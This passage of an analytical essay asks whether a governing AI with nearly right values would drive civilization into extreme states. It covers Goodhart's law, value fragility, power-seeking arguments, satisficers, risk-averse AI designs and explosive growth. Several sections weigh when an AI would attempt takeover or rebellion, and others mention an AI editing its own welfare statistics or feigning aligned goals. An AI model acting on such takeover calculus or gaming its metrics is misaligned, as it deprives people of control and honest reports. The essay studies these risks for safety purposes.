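# Would an AI entrusted with civilization push the world into unprecedented extreme states?

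## The question and its terms

A governing AI is one or more AI systems that make or direct a civilization's main decisions on its behalf, such as how to spend public money, what to build, which research to pursue, and which risks to run. No such system exists. The idea matters to AI safety because people might hand over these decisions step by step, or an AI might take control of them, and either way the future would depend on the system's values.

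The AI's authority could be limited, with a legislature keeping the power to overrule it and rewrite its goals. At the other extreme, the AI could be what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a "Sovereign". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that a Sovereign would accept no human attempt to stop it, so it would be safe only if it wanted exactly what people would want on reflection.

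Suppose the AI narrowly misses that standard. Its values are nearly right in the sense that, in the situations where people trained and tested it, its judgements of better and worse almost always match theirs, and any differences are small. We don't know from this how large the differences would be in situations nobody tested, so much depends on whether the AI would take the world into them.

True value (V) is how good a state of the world is by the standard people would endorse. The proxy (U) is the measure or learned approximation of true value that a system pursues. The error (X) is the difference between them, so U = V + X. Everyday proxies include test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. Sven Neth's forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several ways a proxy can fall short. The proxy may leave out some of the features that matter,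 include them all but weight them wrongly, or track something else that happens to correlate with what people care about. An AI that learned its values from human judgements could have any or all of these flaws.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours states that score high on its proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model it as a threshold. A regulator permits only states whose proxy score exceeds some number, and the higher the number, the greater the pressure. A council that picks the best of three bus timetables exerts far less pressure than a search through billions of possible plans for a city, even if both use the same measure of a good timetable.

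### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The term now covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort into four types.

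In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This happens with every inexact measure. In the extremal variant, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For instance, a wind gauge pushed past its design tolerance may read too low, so a rule for predicting damage from its readings fails in the most severe storms. In the causal variant, intervening breaks the relationship. A planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding cobras.

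Only the extremal variant requires unusual conditions by definition. A governing AI could do harm through the other variants in a world much like today's, so avoiding unusual conditions would not by itself make a flawed proxy safe.

### Why measures part at the extremes

Two measures can agree well across ordinary cases and still disagree about which case is best. Gregory Lewis explains why in a LessWrong post, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). For example, height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of taller American men do not play in the NBA. Similarly, the fastest recorded tennis serves did not come from the best players of their time.

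One explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm. Being very tall, for example, may reduce agility. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every example, and his own explanation doesn't require them. If two correlated measures are plotted against each other, the points form a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point is not its highest. A tighter correlation makes the ellipse thinner, but its ends stay rounded as long as the correlation is imperfect, and with enough cases, some will fall in those rounded ends.

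In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. Probably none of them is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Lewis puts roughly 500 people at three standard deviations in intelligence, and about eleven of them should be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Those eleven have combined scores of five or more, compared with four for a typical member of the top ten. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group, even though the ten most intelligent people are richer on average.

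That last clause limits what follows. If we know only the heights of two strangers, the taller one is still more likely to be better at basketball. With a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above the mean on the predictor should, on average, be two above the mean on the outcome, which is less extreme but still very good.

Scott Alexander's *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) applies the idea to moral theories. Nearly all of them approve of giving to the poor and condemn stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit the same familiar cases. Applied far beyond those cases, the theories reach incompatible conclusions. Alexander compares them to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city, where it hardly matters which train a passenger boards, and then split and run to opposite ends of the map.

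Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, net of suffering, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Today both can campaign for pain relief and against cruelty to animals, and an observer might struggle to tell them apart. But the classical utilitarian's ideal future is a universe full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's is an empty one. An empty universe contains no suffering, so on the strict negative view no amount of bliss could improve on it, and a blissful universe with a single toothache in it would be worse.

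Alexander noticed that this goes beyond Lewis's observation. The person with the strongest arm still has a strong grip, but a universe of euphoric nerve tissue is an abomination by the standards of religious morality. We can therefore distinguish a mild claim, that the state that scores best on the proxy is somewhat worse than the state with the most true value, from a severe claim, that it may be worth nothing at all.

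The severe claim, called value fragility, is that given two value systems that differ only slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will tend to have little worth by the other. Carlsmith traces the best argument for it to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Slightly wrong values may correlate with the right ones within a small set of options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, and if the correlation breaks down there, the state that scores highest on the wrong values is no better in expectation than one drawn at random. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has every human value except the dislike of boredom and fills eternity with a single perfect experience on repeat. Carlsmith also reports that the researcher Katja Grace has a doubt about this example, because removing that dislike entirely is a rather specific way of being "slightly" wrong. He does not consider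 the general argument airtight, and intense optimization is one of the assumptions he thinks are open to question.

### The normal case

The mild claim can be worked out exactly. Let V and the error X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and suppose a process finds a state with U = V + X = 10. Since V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, their expected values given U = 10 are equal. These must add up to 10, so the expected V and the expected error are both 5.

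For normal variables in general, with both averages at zero, the rule is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

*How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman 2023) makes the same point with the example of a government that tests two thousand health interventions. If true quality and measurement noise have the same variance, an intervention that measures 4 has an expected quality of 2. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the noise has nine times the variance, and expected quality is one tenth of the measurement. Even an intervention that measures 10 then has an expected quality of only 1.

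Selecting on an imperfect proxy sacrifices some true value. With equal variances, U has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a score of 10 is roughly seven standard deviations above average. Selecting equally hard on true value itself would have reached a V of about 7, while selecting on the proxy yields an expected V of 5. When there are many states to choose from, the one with the highest U is therefore unlikely to be the one with the highest V. But expected true value keeps rising with U, so a state with U = 20 has an expected V of 10. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa write in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that a proxy of this kind is "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

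Under these assumptions, a governing AI *should* go to extremes. People would get less than the AI's own scores led them to expect, but they would still be better off than if it had held back.

This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though. The model holds the relationship between value and error fixed, so it covers only the regressional variant and excludes the extremal one. It also assumes that error is independent of value. Thomas and Kwa expect that to fail in practice, since more ambitious plans tend both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. Dependence sometimes helps, since a formal proof can be both a great achievement and easy to check. Finally, the normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Where they are less rare, the conclusion can reverse, as Thomas and Kwa prove and as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find in *On Goodhart's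 law, with an application to value alignment*.

### When extremes coincide

*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, a 2026 reply published in the online newsletter *Universal Prior*, questions whether the people who rank highest on one measure must differ from those who rank highest on another. Its main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, a champion bodybuilder, film star, state governor and property millionaire. If success in each field were independent, and each had about 100,000 elite places in a world of eight billion, the expected number of people at the top of four fields would be about one in a hundred billion. The post counts four or five in history. Nobody believes that success in each field is independent, and the post gives the figure only for comparison, but the gap is so wide that some other process must be at work.

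The post suggests feedback as an explanation for why extremes coincide. Bodybuilding titles led to a documentary, the documentary to film roles, and fame to the governor's office. When one success makes the next more likely, or when a single powerful cause drives several outcomes, extremes can coincide more often than the correlation in ordinary cases would suggest. For example, financial assets that had moved separately for years fell together in 2008. With correlated normal variables, by contrast, the chance that the same case ranks highest on both measures tends to zero as the number of cases grows.

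For AI, this means that training a model very hard to be helpful might also make it honest and willing to accept correction, or might equally make it flattering and deceptive. The post's answer to which of these describes AI training is "I don't know", and it treats the question as empirical, which seems right. Remarkable careers show that extremes can occur together, but they don't involve anyone optimizing one quality as a stand-in for another. The reply does establish that a small difference between proxy and true value is not enough to predict a large one at the extremes, because one also has to know what causes the two to move together.

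### Three senses of "extreme"

A state can be extreme because it is unprecedented, because it is at the limit of what is feasible, or because the AI's proxy rates it far higher than ordinary states. Each property can occur without the other two, but people who worry about a governing AI often have all three in mind. For example, if the proxy counts bliss, a universe with all its matter converted into blissful minds would be unprecedented, would exhaust the available resources, and would score far above ordinary states.

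If every country adopted a single time zone, that would be unprecedented. It would still leave nearly all the world's resources free, and a proxy for human welfare would hardly change.

A state can be at the limit of the feasible and still score low on a proxy. A poor farming village that puts all its land and labor into grain cannot have more of anything without giving something else up. Many villages have lived this way, and a proxy that counts years of schooling would rate such a village low. Neth gives a numerical example in which a society can have any amounts of happiness x and beauty y that satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The balanced point (3.32, 3.32) lies on the boundary, and so does (4.25, 0), which has the most happiness possible and no beauty. If the proxy is happiness alone, (4.25, 0) scores much higher than the balanced point, while (0, 4.25), which is also on the boundary, scores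 zero.

Finally, a proxy score can be high even when conditions are neither new nor strained. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes the grades. The recorded grades are then much higher than those of any ordinary class, but the students know only what they knew before. A governing AI that edited its own welfare statistics would do the same thing on a larger scale.

The distinction matters because each kind of extreme state involves a different problem. In an unprecedented state, the AI's values may fail because its training included nothing relevant to that state. At the limit of what is feasible, no resources are spare, so using more for what the proxy counts leaves less for what it omits. Selecting states for their very high scores favours those that the proxy overrates, even when all of them are familiar kinds of state. Evidence that an AI avoids novelty would therefore be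 of little use in predicting whether it will use up every spare resource.

### What the evidence has to settle

For a nearly right governing AI to do lasting harm by way of extreme states, it has to take the world into such states, its values have to fail there, and correction has to come too late. As a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(fail | reach) × P(no timely correction | reach and fail).

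The first factor concerns what the AI does, and estimating it requires first specifying what "extreme" means. The second concerns how U and V relate in the states the AI actually reaches, which may be a small and unusual selection of all extreme states. The third concerns whether anyone notices that true value is falling while the proxy rises, and whether they can still change the proxy or remove the AI when they do. This depends on people and institutions as much as on the AI.

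Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these for an answer to another. Value fragility could be entirely true and still do no harm under an AI that never optimized hard. In the normal case above, the AI goes as far as it can and the world improves. The factors are also conditional because a fast route to an extreme state leaves little time for correction, while a slow one may give people years to see the error grow. Evidence on the three factors comes from arguments about goals and competition, formal models, experiments on trained models, simulations of AI government, and observation of institutions and deployed systems.

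## Arguments from what a governing AI would want

According to the classic argument that a powerful AI would go to extremes, almost any goal would give the AI a reason to acquire and use more resources, because they would help achieve it. When resources are limited, the best plan for achieving a goal usually uses all of them. An AI that can find the best plan and always chooses it will therefore use everything within its reach, arranged in whatever way best achieves its goal. The resulting state of the world would be at the limit of what is feasible and, with advanced technology, unprecedented.

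### More resources for almost any goal

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They are rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects, even though everything could be a red cube. The idea that power and resources are useful for a wide range of final goals is called instrumental convergence.

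Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea using decision theory and concluded that it contains at least some truth. He also warned that it may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, the advice to seek power doesn't help a government choose between a larger army and a larger research budget.

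Most of this literature is about whether an AI would seize control, which a governing AI already has. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists what a rational AI would weigh before attempting a takeover: how content it would be without one, how much it would value the result, how much it would dislike the necessary steps, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He recalls Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is given the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows how few downsides Bostrom imagines takeover would have for the AI. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, the plan would no longer be attractive.

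A governing AI with secure authority gives up almost nothing by exercising more control. For example, it can order a thousandth recount without fighting anyone. But if a legislature can dismiss the AI for wasting money on recounts, each one puts its authority at risk.

### The boundary argument

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

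*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the remark with a theorem from linear programming. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, such as budgets. The plans that meet these constraints form a region with flat sides and corners, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner is a best plan.

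Suppose a governing AI divides 100 units of land between farms (x) and forest (y), so that x + y ≤ 100 and neither can be negative. The feasible region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). If the proxy counts only food, the best plan is (100, 0), which eliminates the forest even though the proxy doesn't penalize forest.

The supplement describes extreme values as certain in the linear case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Suppose that farms and forest need different kinds of land, with 50 units of each. Every plan with x = 50 is then optimal for the proxy, whatever happens to the forest, so (50, 23) is as good as the corners (50, 0) and (50, 50). In the first example, the forest disappeared because it stood on land that farms could use. Whether Russell's "often" is right therefore depends on how much of what people value competes with the proxy for scarce resources.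 With advanced technology, that could be nearly everything, since the AI could use almost any matter and energy for its purposes.

The best plan also depends on the shape of the goal. If the proxy has diminishing returns, such as √x + √y, and farms and forest share the land, the best plan is (50, 50), which uses all the land but takes neither farms nor forest to an extreme. If the proxy peaks at 30 units of farmland and falls beyond that, the AI has a reason to leave 70 units alone. Diminishing returns move the best plan from a corner to the middle of an edge, and only a goal that can be fully satisfied moves it off the boundary. Diminishing returns also don't protect anything the proxy omits. If wetland (z) competes for the same land and the proxy is still √x + √y, the best plan is 50 units of farms, 50 of forest and no wetland.

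*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an AI safety post on the Alignment Forum, adds another qualification, calling Russell's remark "not immediately obvious". The remark is likely to hold when maximization pushes the variables in the objective to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold when those variables need only take plausible values. Even so, a modest target can be dangerous, as the post's title indicates. An AI that must keep a factory's output at exactly 100 widgets a day has a reason to control anything that might disturb production, including the power supply and the workers.

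The supplement also argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that no human or AI has ever had, so practically every choice it faced would be extreme by earlier standards, much as a modern diet is extreme compared with that of our distant ancestors. This argument is about unprecedented states, and it applies even to an AI that maximizes nothing. It doesn't establish how far the AI would go, because an AI with new options could still choose modest ones, just as people with a supermarket nearby can still live on bread and vegetables.

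### What the argument assumes

Carlsmith uses the name "real-world extreme optimization" for the conclusion that sophisticated agents with mature technology will optimize intensely enough for value fragility to matter, and he treats it as a substantive claim about the world. On the standard story, this intensity comes with intelligence, because pursuing any goal with superhuman ability amounts to extreme optimization. Carlsmith suspects that this story overlooks some way in which desires can differ even between equally powerful agents. The usual picture of an AI that wants only paperclips assumes that the AI maximizes a single function, cares only about outcomes, has an unbounded time horizon, and values each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

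Grace challenges the first of these assumptions most strongly. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical agent falls short of it, and she calls such agents pseudo-agents. They range from a thermostat to something that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Near the thermostat end, she imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It doesn't tend to look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing pushes it to become more consistent. Even a system that did try to become consistent might fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

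Grace adds that buyers might not want a maximizer. If maximizing a slightly wrong goal tends to produce bad side effects, customers have a reason to prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This argument has some force for a governing AI, since constitutions and civil services already rely heavily on rules. But a system limited to fixed responses would be of little use in a pandemic or financial crisis that nobody had planned for. People would be handing over decisions partly to get good responses to new problems, which gives them a reason to choose systems that search for plans.

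In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for existential risk from AI avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

An AI can also care about its methods as well as outcomes, and might refuse to lie or break a law whatever it could gain. In Carlsmith's framework, such inhibitions work best when the AI has few routes to its goal. If only deception would work, even a roughly trained aversion to deception may be enough to stop it. An AI with thousands of routes can probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover. A governing AI has many routes because it controls budgets, laws and research programmes. An aversion to particular methods would therefore restrain it less than an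 aversion to the end state itself, such as a world in which people no longer decide anything.

Carlsmith calls the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan for world domination that takes a month. Grace makes the same point with a timed chess game, in which a player should not spend the time building up wealth to invest in better play. She notes that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, which limits the commercial reasons to build AIs that do.

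Governments, however, have to deal with pensions, nuclear waste and the climate, so people would probably want a governing AI to look further ahead than a commercial assistant. But if it discounted future value at 3% a year, a benefit a century away would count for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away for less than a two-millionth. Such an AI would care about the coming decades and have almost no reason to begin settling the galaxy. An AI that did not discount at all might regard everything before the galaxy was settled as preparation for it.

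### A linear goal and one that is nearly satisfied

We can use numbers to test the assumption that value is linear in resources. Let r be the share of all available resources that an AI devotes to its goal, and let the value it gets run from 0 to 1. For an AI with a linear goal, value equals r. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that gets 99% of its possible value from a very small amount of resources and needs "the galaxies" only for the last 1%. If that small amount is a thousandth of the total, the second AI's value reaches 0.99 at r = 0.001 and then rises slowly to 1.

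Both AIs start with a thousandth of the resources and consider taking the rest. Failure would leave them with nothing.

| | Linear goal | Nearly satisfied goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Value added by the rest | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success needed to justify the attempt | above 0.1% | above 99% |

The linear AI would accept odds of almost a thousand to one against success, while the other would refuse if the risk of failure were greater than 1%. We can use the same numbers to work out how strong a competing motive has to be when success is certain. The second AI leaves the rest alone if it gives people's objections a weight of more than 0.01, while the linear AI needs a weight of more than 0.999. Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to make a single paperclip and to spend the week with their family. If they spent a month conquering the world to be surer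 of the paperclip, they would miss that week.

However, both AIs take the rest if they are certain to get it, give up nothing by taking it, and have no other reason not to. Carlsmith points out that even an AI that saw a human-run world as achieving 99% of what is possible could want control for the remaining 1%. Of the cases considered, the one without risk is closest to the situation of a governing AI, which may already direct the resources and not need to gamble to use them.

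Once the AI does use the available resources, the most resource-hungry part of its values determines what most of the universe looks like. Suppose the second AI gets 99% of the possible value from a flourishing Earth and the last 1% from calculating digits of pi. It will use a thousandth of its resources to look after Earth and turn the rest into computers. Carlsmith expects the most resource-hungry part to account for most of an AI's consumption in the long run, but he adds that it is a further assumption that the AI's values have a resource-hungry part at all.

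A goal that is nearly satisfied by a small share of resources is therefore good protection against an AI that would have to take risks or override people to get more, but much weaker protection against one that people have already put in charge of everything. People would keep a flourishing Earth, which is valuable, but they could lose whatever they might have done with the remaining resources.

### Goals that stop at "good enough"

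An obvious remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that seeks a good enough outcome instead of the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that such an agent may not remain a satisficer. In his example, each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, and the agent is satisfied once its expected utility reaches 9, for instance when it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. It then stops making paperclips and doesn't obsessively count the ones it has.

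Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality:

E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U].

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximizer's presence raises expected utility at least as much as a satisficer's does. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others punish maximizers. Suppose a satisficer could reach its target through some complicated strategy and can easily rewrite its own code. It could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. Armstrong concludes that unless its designers rule out every variant of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

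Commenters replied that the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer would be good enough. A satisficer whose prospects already meet its target has no reason to change. A commenter, BruceyB, described a case where the prospects fall short. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected total to 9 and meet her target. She therefore turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

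Another commenter pointed out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite anything if she can commit to a whole strategy at the start. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. This is true of Sally, because only the best strategy reaches her target, but when several strategies reach the target, a satisficer can pick one that isn't the best.

Much of the dispute was about what "satisficer" means. Armstrong's satisficer is satisfied by a high enough expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of 10. A commenter proposed an agent that counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome and maximizes the expected value of that count. It would value the same gamble at almost nothing and prefer nine certain paperclips. But this agent is a maximizer with a bounded goal, and it always has some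 reason to make its nine paperclips a little more certain. Another commenter described a goal worth 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would not want to become an ordinary maximizer, which would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that the remaining disagreement was linguistic, since satisficers in his sense tend to become maximizers and satisficers in the other sense are already maximizers with bounded goals.

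The choice of definition still matters in practice, because under the last one excess counts as failure, as it did with the proxy that peaked at 30 units of farmland. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on similar agents, whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal a given target. Quantilizers instead choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.

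Armstrong's own version also doesn't specify which plan to choose when many are good enough. A governing AI that aimed for an adequate level of welfare would have many such plans, some familiar and some bizarre. It would probably stay close to the present if it searched outward from existing policies and stopped at the first adequate plan, but it might not if it chose at random among all adequate plans. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to help it, and the maximizer could keep going after the satisficer's target was met. Governments delegate most of their work, so this seems a more realistic danger for a governing AI than rewriting itself.

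### Goals that are averse to risk

More recent work tries to give AIs diminishing returns to resources without a fixed stopping point. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. Each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, and utility never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, such an AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

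In the paper's example, a misaligned AI believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace, or about 98% if it puts only a 51% chance on people paying what they promise. If the AI is instead risk-averse, with the same doubts about payment, it does better by cooperating whenever 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50, where x is the payment in dollars. This holds for any x above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. The paper's figure is about $394, equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day.

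An AI can also be too risk-averse. It might steal a near-certain $10 rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. But a wide range of risk aversion would work. If α, the AI's level of risk aversion, were ten thousand times smaller, the payment needed for cooperation would rise to about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be economical for a very capable AI.

The proposal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may not meet this condition, and they expect the main benefit to come earlier, from deals with weaker AIs that could help align their successors. A governing AI with secure control would not meet the condition, because it would no longer risk a failed rebellion. Its utility would be almost flat, so it would have very little reason to take more, but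 as with the nearly satisfied goal, that is enough when taking more has no downside.

Experiments can partly answer whether training can instil such preferences. AIs would have to learn them from choices with small stakes and still act on them when the stakes were astronomical. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-8B and found that the preference carried over in part. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) instead trained four models to imitate their own behaviour when given a written description of a risk-averse character. It then changed the format of the test questions, for example by embedding the decision in a longer piece of work. On questions about risk, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the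 time, against 46% to 57% for versions trained on sample answers or preferences. For the two Gemma models, the versions trained on samples did as well or better.

A governing AI would mostly make decisions about other people's lives and money, and there the evidence is less encouraging. In the Gemma models, where the effect was clearest, risk aversion transferred strongly from dollars to computing time but more weakly to lives saved and to money for someone else. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which would be a drawback in a system that had to plan decades ahead. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors wrote that they were unsure whether risk aversion could be made reliable in superintelligent AIs, and claimed only that the chances were high enough to be worth trying.

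### Whether a less optimized future is worse

All these designs give up something. Carlsmith asks how a less optimized future could be desirable, when "less optimized" seems to just mean "worse". He makes an exception for moral uncertainty and leaves the question open.

Part of the puzzle comes from not specifying the standard by which a state is worse. A state with a lower value of the proxy U is worse according to U by definition, but whether it is also worse according to true value V depends on how the two are related there. In the normal case, where expected V keeps rising with U, an AI that stops early leaves people worse off in expectation. If V falls beyond a certain point, stopping at that point is best. Mild optimization is useful because nobody knows where that point is. A governing AI that did know could build it into its proxy and optimize without restraint.

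If a governing AI with nearly perfect values showed restraint and settled for one good planet, it could forgo a vast number of good lives elsewhere. But resources it left alone would remain available to later people who understand their own values better, and galaxies already converted into the wrong thing may not be recoverable. This favours restraint early on, but less so as confidence in the AI's values grows.

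Keeping humans in charge would not necessarily prevent extreme states either. Carlsmith's claim about extreme optimization covers both misaligned AIs and people with superintelligent help. People who know exactly what they want, and have the means to get it, might also go to extremes. He also wonders whether a future shaped by many agents would be less extreme, but has not found a convincing explanation of why it would be.

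### How near is near enough

The danger of extremes also depends on how wrong the AI's values are. Grace argues that small differences need not be disastrous. People probably differ somewhat in their values even after long reflection, so human values span a range. One person might end up at different places in that range depending on how their reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values inside the range would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. A wider range around it includes values whose holders would behave well under the right incentives, since even very bad people mostly behave when they have nothing to gain from behaving badly. This outer range would be narrower for a governing AI, because the AI would itself control many of the incentives.

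Grace expects the errors from training to be small, provided that training doesn't produce an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Her main evidence comes from image generators. A face without a nose no longer looks human, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Grace thinks that examples in which an AI lacks one whole human value similarly resemble a list written from memory. She cannot describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would really be a moral disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

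The analogy does not cover extreme cases. An image generator produces typical faces, while a maximizer would search for the image that scored highest on some learned measure of how face-like it is. The ability to produce typical faces does not ensure that the highest-scoring image would look like a face. Grace's evidence therefore fits best with her other claim, that AIs may not be maximizers at all. An AI that learned human values as well as image generators have learned faces, and that kept to familiar kinds of plans, could govern quite well.

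Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks paperclips are a misleading example because they are very different from what people want, so even mild pursuit of them yields little of value. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of each. In ordinary circumstances it would behave much as it should, and its behavior would probably diverge from what people want only when conditions became somewhat extreme. He considers it an open question how extreme they would have to be, and for which errors.

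Carlsmith also applies the argument for fragility to people. It sets no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be, so taken at face value it implies that most humans would do badly with the universe by one another's standards, and that even your future self would do badly by yours if a book or a love affair changed you slightly. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. If differences between humans turn out to be less destructive than the argument implies, he writes, that could be a clue about AIs as well. History can supply only part of that evidence, because no human ruler has had the power to rearrange all accessible matter and energy to suit a single set of values.

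## Arguments from competition and accumulating change

The world could also reach extreme states through economic growth alone, without any person or AI aiming for them. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years and grows roughly sevenfold in a century. At 20% a year, it doubles in less than four years and grows about 80-million-fold in a century.

Economies grow by making better things as well as more things, so an economy 80 million times larger would not need 80 million times as many factories. But growth that does use more energy reaches physical limits sooner than we might expect. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. Energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 50 years if it grew by 20% a year, and in about 460 years if it grew by 2%. Either rate eventually leads to unprecedented conditions, but the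 higher one leaves people much less time to find out whether an AI's values still work in them.

### Whether AI could cause explosive growth

Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times faster than today's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines two main arguments that AI could cause it. The first is that AI could replace labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that in the past, people could accumulate machines but still needed workers to go with them, so human labour eventually limited output. If AI and robots did all the work, machines could build more machines. Suppose each dollar's worth of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, and its owners reinvest half. The stock of machinery then grows by 20% a year, ignoring wear, even if nobody invents anything. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of automating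 nearly all work and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

The second argument is that AI could do the research that produces new ideas, which raise output and so pay for more research. However, ideas seem to be getting harder to find, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses this to question forecasts of acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and higher output outweighs these diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite.

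Most economists who doubt this emphasize bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a chain of tasks that are all essential. In a simple version with two tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (1/a + 1/b),

where a and b are the amounts of each task. If both are 2, output is 1. If AI makes the first task unlimited and people still do the second at the old rate, output only rises to 2.

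Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to US data. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, because most of the gain came from moving more tasks to fast-improving machines. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They call the numbers preliminary and identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as "heroic".

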